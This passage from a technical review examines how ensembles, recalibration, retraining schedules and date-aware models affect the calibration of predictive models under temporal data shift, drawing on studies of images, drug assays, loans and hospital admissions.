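This compares the actual squared error with the squared error that the model's own probabilities imply. It is zero for a calibrated model, positive for an overconfident one and negative for an underconfident one. (It can also be zero for a miscalibrated model whose errors cancel.) For $M$ equally weighted members,

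$$\text{DC}(\text{average})=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i}\text{DC}(p_i)-\frac{1}{M^2}\sum_{i,j}\mathbb{E}\left[(p_i-p_j)^2\right].$$

The subtracted term measures disagreement between members and cannot be negative. In the example, subtracting it changes DC from 0 to −0.058 in the training year and from 0.090 to 0.008 in the later year. Averaging therefore worsens calibration when the members are calibrated and improves it when they are overconfident, most of all when their overconfidence matches their disagreement.

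### What real members have in common

The two signals were independent, but the networks in a deep ensemble learn from the same cases and make many of the same mistakes. If both members receive the same signal in half of all cases, the average's ECE in the training year is 0.048 instead of 0.096, and its NLL is 0.465 instead of 0.429. Averaging then improves NLL and worsens calibration by half as much as it did with independent signals.

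Averaging does not reduce some shared errors. An ensemble's average prediction is the mean of its members' average predictions. If all members underestimate the default rate, as the LendingClub models did in 2016, the ensemble underestimates it by the average of their errors, however many members it has. It then needs an intercept correction as much as a single model does.

### Corrupted images and advertising clicks

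Ensembles' reputation under shift comes largely from a 2019 comparison by Ovadia and colleagues. They trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and tested them on photographs artificially damaged in 16 ways, such as blur and noise, at five intensities. They used ensembles of ten models and fitted the temperature on undamaged validation images. The table gives medians over the damaged versions of each test set.

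| Method | CIFAR-10: ECE | CIFAR-10: NLL | ImageNet: ECE | ImageNet: NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.127 | 1.120 | 0.102 | 2.912 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.871 | 0.072 | 2.837 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.034 | 0.771 | 0.043 | 3.046 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.037 | 0.653 | 0.032 | 2.446 |

Ensembles had the lowest NLL on both collections, and their advantage over temperature scaling in ECE grew as the damage increased. On CIFAR-10, a quarter of the damaged versions had an ECE above 0.180 with temperature scaling and above 0.110 with the ensemble. Under medium or strong damage, single networks with twice as many filters did no better than ordinary ones, so the ensembles' advantage did not come merely from their size. On ImageNet, dropout more than halved the single network's ECE but worsened its NLL.

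Ovadia and colleagues also tested the methods on 37 million advertising impressions, replacing categories in the inputs with random ones to imitate categories that appear and disappear over time. The ensemble's median NLL was 0.552, against 0.788 for a single network, but their ECEs were almost the same (0.100 and 0.097). Temperature scaling worsened both measures. The variational network had been the most robust method on handwritten digits, but it was hard to train on these data and had an NLL of 7.48, far worse than a constant forecast.

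All these shifts were artificial. Blurring a photograph changes the input but not the label or the class frequencies. This favors ensembles, because their members disagree on unfamiliar inputs. The comparison also put recalibration at a disadvantage, since the temperature was never fitted to shifted data. Lehmann and colleagues added simulated clouds to satellite images and found that deep ensembles helped at moderate severity but still left a large calibration error.

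### Recalibrating the members or the average

A developer with both an ensemble and a calibration set can recalibrate each member and then average their predictions, or average first and then recalibrate the result. Rahaman and Thiery compared the two orders on CIFAR-100, where the training and test photographs come from the same source.

| Prediction | Accuracy | ECE | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single networks | 70.8% | 9.8% | 1.17 |
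| Their average | 78.4% | 5.9% | 0.782 |
| Single networks, each with its own temperature | 70.8% | 2.1% | 1.07 |
| Average of these | 78.4% | 13.2% | 0.859 |
| Average first, then one temperature | 78.4% | 3.4% | 0.770 |

The raw networks were overconfident, so averaging them lowered the ECE. The recalibrated networks were no longer overconfident, and averaging them raised the ECE more than sixfold. Averaging the networks first and then recalibrating gave the lowest NLL and a low ECE.

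*Should Ensemble Members Be Calibrated?* (Wu and Gales, 2021) explains why the ensemble in the fourth row had to be poorly calibrated. Each member gives its own top class at least as much probability as it gives the ensemble's top class, so an ensemble cannot be more confident than its members are on average. If the members are calibrated, their average confidence equals their average accuracy, so an ensemble that is more accurate than its members must be underconfident. Here the ensemble was 7.6 percentage points more accurate than its members. Subtracting the members' own ECE of 2.1% leaves an ECE of at least 5.5% for the ensemble.

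The effect also appears in data other than photographs. *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?* (2025) studies deep ensembles that forecast the phases of El Niño. The single networks were already well calibrated, and averaging their probabilities made ECE worse. According to the paper, this can happen with any method that gains accuracy by averaging probabilities, including variational networks.

Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, made the opposite recommendation for shifted data. They trained 420 models on eight tasks and formed ensembles of three. The tasks had shifts that occur in practice, such as new mammogram scanners, different tissue stains and wildlife cameras in new places. On the shifted data, the ensembles were better calibrated than single models under every recalibration method, and applying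 temperature scaling to the members before averaging consistently gave a lower ECE than applying it afterwards. On unshifted data from five of the eight tasks, applying it afterwards was better.

The two-signal table shows how both results can be right. Recalibrating the average removes its underconfidence, which is an error on data like the calibration set but can help once the members become less accurate. In that example, the average without a final temperature has the lower ECE once the signals' accuracy drops below about 72%, and the lower NLL below about 73%. The better order therefore depends on how far the members' accuracy will fall, which a developer can estimate by trying both orders on past years.

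Rahaman and Thiery ran one test under shift, on photographs with added noise. Averaging first and then fitting a temperature cut the ensemble's ECE from 15.1% to 1.7%. This does not contradict the later study. The members were trained with *mixup*, which blends pairs of images and their labels and tends to make networks underconfident, so there was no overconfidence for averaging to offset. Rahaman and Thiery also did not try recalibrating the members first in this test.

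Roschewitz and colleagues also found that classifiers that started from large pretrained image models were much better calibrated under shift than those trained from scratch, and that ensembles of them were the best calibrated overall. Adding a few unrelated pictures to the calibration set, as examples of inputs the model should be unsure about, improved the calibration of single models under shift but often worsened that of ensembles. A likely reason is that the unrelated pictures and the averaging both lower confidence, and together they lower it too far. The study measured ECE and the Brier score, not NLL, and did not test any shift from earlier to later years.

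### Fifteen drug assays over time

Friesacher and colleagues tested models on data that changed naturally, which is rare. They used 15 assays from the drug company AstraZeneca, each with between 5,082 and 92,161 compounds. Seven are target-based, meaning they measure whether a compound acts on the protein that a project is studying. The other eight measure properties that matter for any drug, such as solubility, toxicity and how fast the liver breaks the compound down. The models predict from a compound's structure whether it belongs to the preferred class, for example whether it is potent enough.

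The chronological split described earlier uses one, two or three time spans for training, one for calibration and one for testing. This gives 21 settings for the target-based assays and 24 for the general ones. The methods compared were a random forest, a single network, a deep ensemble of 25 networks, Monte Carlo dropout with 400 passes per compound, and a variational network. They were scored by binary cross-entropy, which is the NLL, and by *adaptive calibration error*, here the average gap over ten bins with equal numbers of compounds. Every method ran ten times, and a method counted as "among the best" if a t-test found no significant difference between it and the best method.

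The target-based assays changed much more, because chemists move from one family of compounds to another during a project. In one, the share of preferred compounds went from 30% to 72%, 47%, 19% and finally 8%. The share in the solubility assay stayed between 43% and 53%.

On the target-based assays, the single network and the ensemble were each among the best by cross-entropy in 13 of 21 settings. By calibration error, the single network was among the best in 11 and the ensemble in 13. The ensemble had a clearer advantage on the general assays. It was among the best by calibration error in 13 of 24 settings, compared with 11 for the variational network, 7 for dropout and 5 for the single network. By cross-entropy it was again among the best in 13, compared with 8 for dropout and 7 for the variational network.

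A tie with the ensemble probably means that the gain from averaging was too small to stand out from the variation between training runs, not that averaging had no effect. By Jensen's inequality, an ensemble should do at least as well by cross-entropy as the average single network trained in the same way. Single networks vary a lot between runs. On one assay, their AUC was 0.586 with a standard deviation of 0.065, and the ensemble's was 0.614 with a standard deviation of 0.006, yet the two counted as equally good.

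Ensembles helped least where the compounds had changed most, which is surprising because they are supposed to be especially useful on unfamiliar inputs. Friesacher and colleagues suspect that changing class frequencies are the cause. This is plausible, because averaging models leaves their mean prediction unchanged and so doesn't correct for a shift in class frequencies. But the study can't confirm this, because the assays with large changes in class frequency also had large changes in chemistry.

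Recalibration did not reliably improve the ensemble's calibration. In the settings with three training spans, Platt scaling or Venn-Abers predictors lowered its calibration error on four of the seven target-based assays and four of the eight general ones. The benefit shrank as the compounds in the calibration span became less similar to those in the test span, especially for the target-based assays.

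The published cross-entropies of the single networks suggest one way in which recalibration fails. In two target-based assays, the share of preferred compounds dipped in the calibration span and then recovered:

| Assay | Share in training, calibration and test spans | Cross-entropy before Platt scaling | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| TB-3 | 78%, 69%, 79% | 0.49 | 0.56 |
| TB-6 | 75%, 66%, 75% | 0.54 | 0.65 |
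| TB-5 | 10%, 25%, 12% | 0.53 | 0.39 |

In TB-3 and TB-6, the map apparently learned a temporary frequency and applied it after the frequency had returned to normal. TB-5 shows that this isn't a rule. Its share also moved and came back, but the unmodified network was so poor that even a misleading map improved it. (A constant forecast of 12% would have scored 0.37.)

The best method also changed from one period to the next. Measured by cross-entropy, only three of the seven target-based assays had a method that was among the best in all three settings. It was dropout for one assay, the single network for another and the ensemble for the third. Four of the eight general assays had such a method. Friesacher and colleagues conclude that the comparison needs repeating whenever newer data arrive. Similarly, the accuracy advantage of the malware-detection ensembles discussed earlier faded within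 months.

### Members from different years

The ensembles discussed so far each combine models trained on the same period. An organisation that trains a new model each year could instead keep the old ones and weight them by how well they have predicted recent outcomes. One simple scheme starts with equal weights. After each outcome, it multiplies each model's weight by the probability that model assigned to the outcome, then rescales the weights to sum to one.

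Over any sequence of cases, the total NLL of this weighted average exceeds that of the best single member by at most $\ln M$, where $M$ is the number of members. This is because the weighted average's probability for the whole sequence of outcomes is the mean of the members' probabilities for that sequence, and this mean is at least $1/M$ of the largest one. With five members, the excess is at most 1.61 in total, or 0.0016 per case over 1,000 cases.

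Such an ensemble can adapt when earlier conditions return. Suppose one member was trained on normal years and gives borrowers default probabilities of 0.05 or 0.80, as model C did. Another was trained on a recession that doubled every borrower's odds of default, so it gives 0.095 or 0.89. If a similar recession begins, the second member's NLL is lower by an average of about 0.019 per loan. After 100 outcomes its weight is typically about seven times the other's, and after 300 it has nearly all the weight. If the lender has to wait twelve months for outcomes, the weights still shift a year late.

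The scheme adapts slowly when conditions keep changing. If one member is better than another by 0.01 per case over 1,000 cases, it ends up with about 22,000 times the weight, and the weights become even again only after it has been worse by 0.01 per case for another 1,000 cases. Common remedies are to reduce the influence of old outcomes, for example by halving it each year, or to guarantee each member a minimum weight.

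Weighting also cannot extrapolate a trend. Suppose the event rate falls steadily from 20% to 12% over five years and one member is trained on each year, so that the members' average predictions are 20%, 18%, 16%, 14% and 12%. Equal weights give 16%. If the rate falls to 10% the next year, the equally weighted ensemble is six points too high and the newest model alone only two. No weighted average of these predictions can be below 12%. Correcting each member's intercept on the latest outcomes before averaging would remove most of the older members' disadvantage while keeping their information about which cases are riskier.

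The weighted average usually needs recalibration as well. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of 50 years of research, describes a method by Ranjan and Gneiting that passes the weighted average through the cumulative distribution function of a beta distribution. This function rises from 0 to 1, and its shape depends on two parameters. Maximum likelihood, which minimizes NLL on past cases, can fit these parameters and the weights together. In the two-signal example, setting both parameters to 3 changes 0.8 to 0.942 and leaves 0.5 unchanged, which is almost exactly the correction needed in the training year. When the members come from different years, this fit should use recent cases, for the same reason that a temperature from the training year did harm in the later one.

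These arguments are based on arithmetic. Tests of the ECE and NLL of such year-by-year ensembles on later data seem to be rare, so it is unclear how often they beat a single recent model with a refitted intercept.

### How many members are worth their cost

An ensemble of $M$ networks needs $M$ times the storage of a single network and $M$ times the compute for training and prediction. Monte Carlo dropout stores only one network but still needs many passes for each prediction. A variational network also needs many passes, and it takes about twice the storage of an ordinary network because each weight has a mean and a standard deviation. The extra passes hardly matter for a bank that scores its loans once a month, but they may rule a method out for an advertising auction, which needs an answer almost immediately.

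The benefit of each additional member shrinks quickly. If the members differ only in their random starts, the expected Brier score of an ensemble of $M$ is $B+V/M$, where $B$ is the score of an infinitely large ensemble and $V$ comes from the variance between members. Two members give half of the possible gain, five give 80%, ten give 90% and 25 give 96%. These shares also hold approximately for NLL if the members do not disagree too strongly. In one experiment by Rahaman and Thiery, the Brier score was 0.464 for one network and 0.440 for four. From these two values, the formula predicts 0.436 for eight and 0.434 for fifteen, and the measured values were 0.435 and 0.432. Ovadia and colleagues also found that five members gave most of the gain on damaged photographs.

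Calibration can instead worsen as networks are added. In the same experiment by Rahaman and Thiery, the individual networks were underconfident, and the ECE rose from 7.3% for one network to 12.4% for four and 13.9% for fifteen. A large ensemble chosen for its Brier score or NLL can therefore need more recalibration than a small one.

Friesacher and colleagues doubt that training 25 networks is worthwhile for assays with large shifts and suggest using a single network instead. For more stable assays, they suggest the variational network as a substitute that needs less computation. This is risky because their variational network sometimes performed badly. Its AUC was 0.51 on the solubility assay, where the single network reached 0.78, and 0.29 on one target-based assay, which is worse than chance.

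Before training a full ensemble, an organisation can estimate the gain by training just two networks from different random starts on older data, averaging their probabilities and computing the NLL on a later year whose outcomes are known. The reduction from the mean of the two networks' separate NLLs is roughly half of what an ensemble of any size could achieve. If averaging two networks lowers the NLL by 0.002 and fitting an intercept on the previous year's outcomes lowers it by 0.02, the intercept is the better choice.

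## Retraining, update schedules and models that use the date

Retraining fits the model again on newer cases, so it can use all the inputs rather than only the old score. This helps when a change affects cases with the same score differently. In the earlier example of a drug that helped only one of two groups with the same score, the best recalibration removed 0.014 of the 0.031 in avoidable NLL. A retrained model can distinguish the two groups, so it can remove the rest. It can also correct the order of groups that the old score now ranks wrongly.

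### What retraining risks

Retraining a full model takes more recent cases than fitting a recalibration map. In a logistic regression with $k$ coefficients and $n$ training cases, estimation error adds about $k/(2n)$ to the expected NLL on new cases. With 30 coefficients and 1,000 recent cases, this is 0.015, which cancels almost all of retraining's gain over recalibration in the drug example. Refitting only an intercept on the same cases adds 0.0005.

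Helli and colleagues encountered this trade-off on ten real data sets, none with more than about 1,500 cases. They trained three kinds of boosted decision trees either on the whole training period or only on its most recent interval. Using only the most recent interval raised the ECE on later periods from 0.172 to 0.221 for CatBoost and from 0.140 to 0.172 for LightGBM, but left it almost unchanged for XGBoost.

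Combining an old model with a new one keeps the old data useful. Zhang, Xue and colleagues (2022), in *A Transfer Learning Approach to Correct the Temporal Performance Drift*, predicted kidney injury at a Kansas medical centre, where incidence fell from 16.9% in 2010 to 12.8% in 2017. For each later year, they adapted a model from 2010 and 2011 to the new data, trained a second model on the new data alone, and combined the two with a logistic regression. The combination consistently had a higher AUC than the new model alone. They measured only AUC, so the effect on calibration is unknown. If the logistic regression is fitted on cases that either model trained on, that model's predictions will look more accurate than they really are, and the combined probabilities will probably be too extreme.

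New labels may also reflect the use of the old model. *Advanced cardiovascular risk prediction in the emergency department* argues that using T-MACS, a model for assessing possible heart attacks, changes both the mix of patients and the relation between predictors and outcomes. Successful treatment of high-scoring patients distorts both retraining and recalibration, but retraining spreads the error over many coefficients, where it is harder to notice than a bend in a single recalibration curve. Adding treatment as an input helps, as long as doctors treated some patients and not other, similar ones.

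Finally, a retrained model may need new approval. Rahman and Tabassum point out that if scores change sharply, risk committees and regulators may have to approve a lender's cut-offs again.

An organisation can use a statistical test to choose between recalibration and retraining. Jenkins and colleagues recommend considering a closed test procedure by Vergouwe and colleagues, which compares a fully refitted model with simpler updates and selects a simpler update unless the full refit fits the recent data clearly better. Even in small samples, this procedure sometimes selects a full refit over an update to the intercept alone.

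### Loans from 2010 to 2018

Rahman and Tabassum provide the most direct comparison of recalibration and retraining over many years, using data on 1.35 million LendingClub loans. They trained boosted trees with ten inputs on the loans from before 2010 and scored several update policies on each of the next nine years. They assumed a cost of 1 unit for a recalibration and 5 for a retraining.

| Policy | Mean AUC | Mean ECE | Mean Brier score | Volatility | Cost |
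|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 0.608 | 0.035 | 0.147 | 0.032 | 0 |
| Isotonic recalibration every year | 0.608 | 0.026 | 0.145 | 0.042 | 9 |
| Retraining every year | 0.661 | 0.025 | 0.140 | 0.031 | 45 |
| Updates triggered by drift | 0.641 | 0.032 | 0.143 | 0.029 | 12 |

Yearly recalibration gave 87% of the ECE improvement that retraining gave, but only 28% of the Brier score improvement. The rest of retraining's Brier improvement came mostly from better refinement, which also raised the AUC by 0.053. A lender using only ECE would see almost no reason to retrain.

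The 0.053 gain in AUC probably overstates the benefit of *newer* data. LendingClub was a young company in 2009, so the frozen model must have learned from far fewer loans than its successors. In the credit audit described earlier, whose first models were trained on over 130,000 loans, retraining three years later raised the AUC by at most 0.016. The audit used other models and a shorter gap, but it suggests that much of the 0.053 came from having more loans.

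The last policy in the table first measures how much the inputs have changed. If they have changed little, it does nothing. After a moderate change, it recalibrates if ECE has passed an alarm level. After a large change, it retrains, and also recalibrates if ECE or AUC is poor. Rahman and Tabassum conclude that this policy is about 73% cheaper than yearly retraining and has lower volatility, which is the average year-to-year change in AUC plus the average year-to-year change in ECE.

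The claim about steadiness is doubtful for several reasons. Rahman and Tabassum built the drift thresholds from the drift values of the same nine years and set the alarm levels from the frozen model's results in those years. They then compared 23 distinct policies and picked the one with the lowest volatility within a cost limit. Because the results are noisy, the policy that looks best of the 23 will usually do worse in new years.

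The confidence intervals also overlap almost completely, at 0.026 to 0.069 for the triggered policy and 0.028 to 0.066 for yearly retraining. The frozen model's volatility of 0.032 lies outside its own interval of 0.033 to 0.078, probably because the bootstrap draws the nine years at random and so loses their order. If ECE rose steadily from 0.01 to 0.09 in steps of 0.01, for example, the average yearly change would be 0.01, but two years drawn at random would differ by 0.03 on average. The intervals therefore reflect the volatility of shuffled years, which is higher than that of years in their real order.

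Low volatility is also a questionable goal. A model that is equally bad every year has a volatility of zero, while a retraining that greatly improves the AUC counts as instability. One of the other policies made one recalibration fewer than the chosen policy and had a mean ECE of 0.026 instead of 0.032. It lost because its volatility was 0.035. Most lenders would presumably prefer the better calibration. (Counting only the years in which performance got worse, yearly retraining was steadier than the triggered policy anyway.)

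The rule also fails to respond when the inputs are stable, however high ECE is, so it would miss the recession in the earlier borrower example.

Yearly recalibration had the highest volatility. Rahman and Tabassum suspect that the isotonic maps overfit noise in small yearly samples. This is plausible for the first years, but LendingClub issued well over 100,000 loans a year from 2013, so a more likely explanation for those years is that each map adjusts predictions to the previous year's default rate, and the gap between that rate and the current year's varies.

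### Emergency departments in Perth

Two simulations from 2026 test more frequent updates. Both use models that predict at triage, when a nurse first assesses a patient, whether the hospital will admit the patient. Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model*, used 409,307 visits to Perth Children's Hospital between July 2018 and June 2024. They tested nine retraining schedules and a frozen model on the last five years of the data. They report AUC and the bed error, which compares the sum of a day's predicted probabilities with the number of children admitted that day.

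| Retraining | Mean AUC | Mean bed error |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly | 0.843 | 2.57 |
| Monthly | 0.844 | 2.73 |
| Every three months | 0.842 | 3.69 |
| Every six months | 0.840 | 3.53 |
| Yearly | 0.837 | 4.08 |
| Every three years | 0.843 | 5.86 |
| Never | 0.822 | 7.69 |

The frozen model's bed error rose from 2.7 in 2019 to 10.6 in 2024, when the hospital admitted fewer than 40 children a day. Its AUC fell from 0.852 to 0.799. Most of the deterioration came after January 2022, around the time of Western Australia's first large COVID-19 wave.

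Averaged over the simulation, the calibration intercept was 0.034 with weekly retraining and 0.321 for the frozen model, so the true odds of admission were about 1.4 times the odds the frozen model predicted. At 187 visits a day, that amounts to about seven more admissions a day than the model predicted, which is close to its average bed error. The frozen model's main problem was therefore that its predictions were too low overall.

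ECE was 0.031 with weekly retraining and 0.052 without it. These figures probably understate the difference in calibration. If the researchers computed ECE week by week, as they did their main measures, each weekly value comes from about 1,300 visits, and small-sample bias alone would give even a perfectly calibrated model an ECE of about 0.02.

Williams and colleagues recommend retraining at least monthly, since monthly retraining was not significantly worse than weekly. The exact ranking of the longer intervals is less reliable. Retraining every six months did slightly better than every three months, and the three-year schedule allowed only one or two updates in the simulation, so its result depends heavily on whether they fell before or after the change in 2022. Computing time hardly matters, because a full retraining took about five minutes on four graphics processors, or a little over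 four hours a year on the weekly schedule. Checking and approving 52 models a year would be a much larger burden.

The second simulation, *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* (Williams, Sinha and colleagues, 2026), covers a general hospital in the same city. A boosted-tree model trained on 133,814 visits from 2016 and 2017 predicted admission for 455,496 visits from 2018 to 2023.

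| Retraining | ECE | AUC | Brier score | Bed error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.047 | 0.875 | 0.119 | 7.42 |
| Every six months | 0.026 | 0.893 | 0.105 | 4.02 |
| Every three months | 0.028 | 0.892 | 0.105 | 4.48 |

Retraining clearly helped, but doing it twice as often brought no further improvement. The bed error rose over the years under both schedules, even as the AUC improved, probably because new data was added to the training set without removing old data. By the end of 2022, that year's visits made up about 15% of the training data. The admission rate then jumped from 28.1% in 2022 to 32.5% in 2023, and a model that gives all past years equal weight adapts slowly to such a change. Williams and colleagues suggest testing shorter training windows.

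An error of 7.42 beds among roughly 208 visits a day is 0.036 per visit, about three quarters of the frozen model's ECE. The fraction is about the same for half-yearly retraining. (This assumes that errors on different days can cancel in the bed error, as they must have for it to be only 0.035 beds on the training data.) A new intercept every few months might therefore have removed much of the calibration error at either hospital, but neither study tested recalibration alone. A new intercept could not have produced the gains in AUC.

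*Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models* compared recalibration with other kinds of update for predicting deaths. Frequent recalibration performed best and was the least sensitive to the update interval and the length of the data window. This doesn't contradict the results from Perth, because deaths are much rarer than admissions. Each update therefore used fewer events, which favours methods such as recalibration that fit only a few parameters.

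### Updating when calibration gets worse

A fixed schedule can update a model that is still fine and leave a bad one in use for months. Vanderbilt University Medical Center (2020) calls preset schedules inefficient and sometimes detrimental, and describes an alternative by Sharon Davis, Michael Matheny and colleagues. Their system compares predictions with outcomes as these arrive and alerts staff when calibration deteriorates. It works roughly as follows:

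1. Each new outcome slightly adjusts a calibration curve, so the curve always reflects recent cases.
2. The distance between a prediction and the curve gives a current estimate of the model's error.
3. The system keeps a window of recent errors and checks whether they have increased within it.
4. If they have, it raises an alert and offers the cases since the change as data for an update.

The third step uses *adaptive windowing*. As *One or two things we know about concept drift* explains, this method splits the window at every possible point into an older and a newer part, and looks for the largest difference between their averages, allowing for chance. The window can grow long while nothing changes, and it shrinks after an alert. In the simulations by Davis and colleagues, the windows offered for updating contained mostly cases from after the change.

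Frequent checks make false alarms hard to avoid. If a hospital tests calibration once a month and each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one in a year is 46%. Lowering the chance per test to 0.4% brings the yearly figure back to about 5% but delays real alarms. With 1,000 outcomes a month and an event rate of 10%, a true rise of one percentage point would then trigger an alarm in any given month only about 3.5% of the time. Pooling twelve months of outcomes, as a growing window can, would show the same rise clearly, at 3.7 standard errors. *Driftage* notes that adaptive windowing has its own sensitivity setting, and that a tolerant setting can miss real drift.

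Boulanger proposes a simpler trigger for intensive care, which is to recalibrate when ECE over a rolling window stays above a tolerance. Requiring a sustained rise filters out some noise, but the tolerance still has to allow for ECE's bias in small samples.

Triggered updates have worked under extreme conditions. *Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival* predicted 28-day survival in COVID-19 patients, starting with New York's first wave. After every 500 patients, the system checked calibration on the latest 2,000 and updated the model if the error exceeded a threshold. The updated regressions and boosted trees always did better than their original versions. But a model that is never updated is easy to beat in a pandemic, and updating after every 500 patients regardless of the error might have worked as well.

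A trigger based on all patients can also miss changes in a small group. If predictions become ten percentage points too low for 5% of patients, the average prediction is off by only half a point. *Emerging algorithmic bias* monitored models of surgical risk from 2014 to 2023 across the whole population, which it describes as current practice.

Recalibration warrants a more sensitive trigger than retraining, because a false alarm leads only to a new intercept rather than a new model that needs a new approval. The comparison with a newly trained model described earlier is a better signal for retraining than calibration error, which recalibration alone may remove. If the analyst first recalibrates both models in the same way, the remaining difference in NLL is what retraining would add.

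### Models that extrapolate the change

All these updates react to changes that have already happened. A model that takes the date as an input can instead extrapolate a trend. Jenkins and colleagues describe this as the simplest kind of *dynamic model*, which can give patients with the same characteristics different predicted risks in different years.

Using the year as an input improves predictions when a trend in the event rate continues, but makes them worse when the trend reverses. In the earlier example, where the rate rises from 10% to 14% over five training years, a model that ignores the date predicts about 12% for the sixth year, and a logistic regression that includes the year predicts 15.3%. If the rate reaches 15%, the logistic regression is nearly right. If the rate stays at 14%, its prediction is 1.3 points too high, while the model without the date is about 2 points too low.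 If the rate falls back to 10%, the logistic regression is 5.3 points too high and the model without the date is about 2 points too high.

Many popular models can't extrapolate even when given the date. A decision tree can learn that cases after 2013 differ from earlier ones, but it then treats 2014 and 2020 alike. Neural networks have a different weakness. According to *Understanding the Limits of Deep Tabular Methods with Temporal Shift* (2025), they usually convert inputs from all periods into internal features in the same way, which implicitly assumes that the data do not change.

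Helli and colleagues note that none of 13 special training methods consistently beat ordinary training on *Wild-Time*, the benchmark with the yearbook portraits. Training for invariance across years did no better on the intensive-care data from Boston.

Helli and colleagues used a different approach in Drift-Resilient TabPFN. The original TabPFN is a neural network that takes a whole labelled data set together with new cases and returns class probabilities for those cases in one pass, without fitting anything to that data set. It is trained beforehand on millions of artificial data sets. Each is generated by a random causal network in which every variable is a weighted combination of others plus noise. Some of the variables are inputs and one is the outcome.

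The drift-resilient version adds a second random network, which takes the date and changes a few of the weights in the first. Causes may therefore grow stronger or weaker over time, sometimes several together. During training, the model is given labelled cases from the early periods and predicts the later ones. After about 30 million such data sets, it has learned typical ways in which change continues. Helli and colleagues also tried a simpler way of encoding the date, with almost the same results, so the gain came from the drifting artificial data.

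On ten real data sets, Drift-Resilient TabPFN had an ECE of 0.062 on later periods. The best competitor, an ordinary TabPFN with the date as an input, had 0.083, and boosted trees with the date had between 0.133 and 0.161. AUC hardly improved, from 0.820 for the best competitor to 0.822. On eight artificial data sets with stronger drift, AUC rose from 0.749 to 0.844 and ECE fell from 0.164 to 0.126.

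The comparison somewhat favors the new method, because Helli and colleagues tuned the boosted trees for AUC and didn't recalibrate them. They also report no NLL. The "periods" in the heart-disease data are age groups of patients, and those in the housing data are the years in which the houses were built, so neither reflects when the cases arrived.

Oddly, the model's ECE was higher on held-back cases from the training period (0.103) than on later periods (0.062). Small test sets could explain this, although Helli and colleagues do not say so. The in-period test used only a tenth of the cases from the training period. For a data set of 1,300 cases, that means roughly 40 to 100 cases, compared with 260 to 900 from later periods. With ten filled bins, noise alone would give a perfectly calibrated model an ECE of about 0.13 on 70 cases and about 0.05 on 600. No method had an in-period ECE below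 0.095, which fits this explanation. But the model may also be underconfident on periods it was trained on, because its training rewards predictions that allow for change. Measuring ECE on later-period samples as small as the in-period test set would help to separate the two explanations.

The original design handles only about a thousand cases, so it could not have used the LendingClub data. Newer models of this type accept far more, but researchers have mostly tested versions that were not specially trained for drift. *Beyond IID* (2026) compared three of them with eight conventional models on 142 data sets, some of which were split chronologically. The new models did worse on the chronological data sets as a group. Data set size explained most of the gap, since 57% of those data sets had more than 100,000 training cases, compared with 8% of the others. After adjusting for size, the chronological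 split made no significant difference.

*Beyond IID* used log loss only for problems with more than two classes and did not report ECE. Recalibration usually improved that log loss, and across models, omitting recalibration gave the better average rank on only 18% of the data sets. TabPFN-2.6, a descendant of the original TabPFN, was one of two models that recalibration made worse. Direct successors to Drift-Resilient TabPFN that both train on drifting data and are tested for calibration on later years seem to be rare.

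Models that read their training data at prediction time are easier to update. An organisation can replace old cases with new ones without retraining, although it still has to wait for the new cases' outcomes. It also has to choose which past cases to supply. *TabDivER* (2026) warns that cases with similar inputs can have different labels in different periods, so a search for the most similar past cases may return outdated ones. It proposes a more varied selection, which helped the second version of TabPFN on chronological tests but added noise for LimiX, a model that already selects relevant cases. Giving preference to recent cases would address outdated labels more directly, but would leave fewer cases to learn from.
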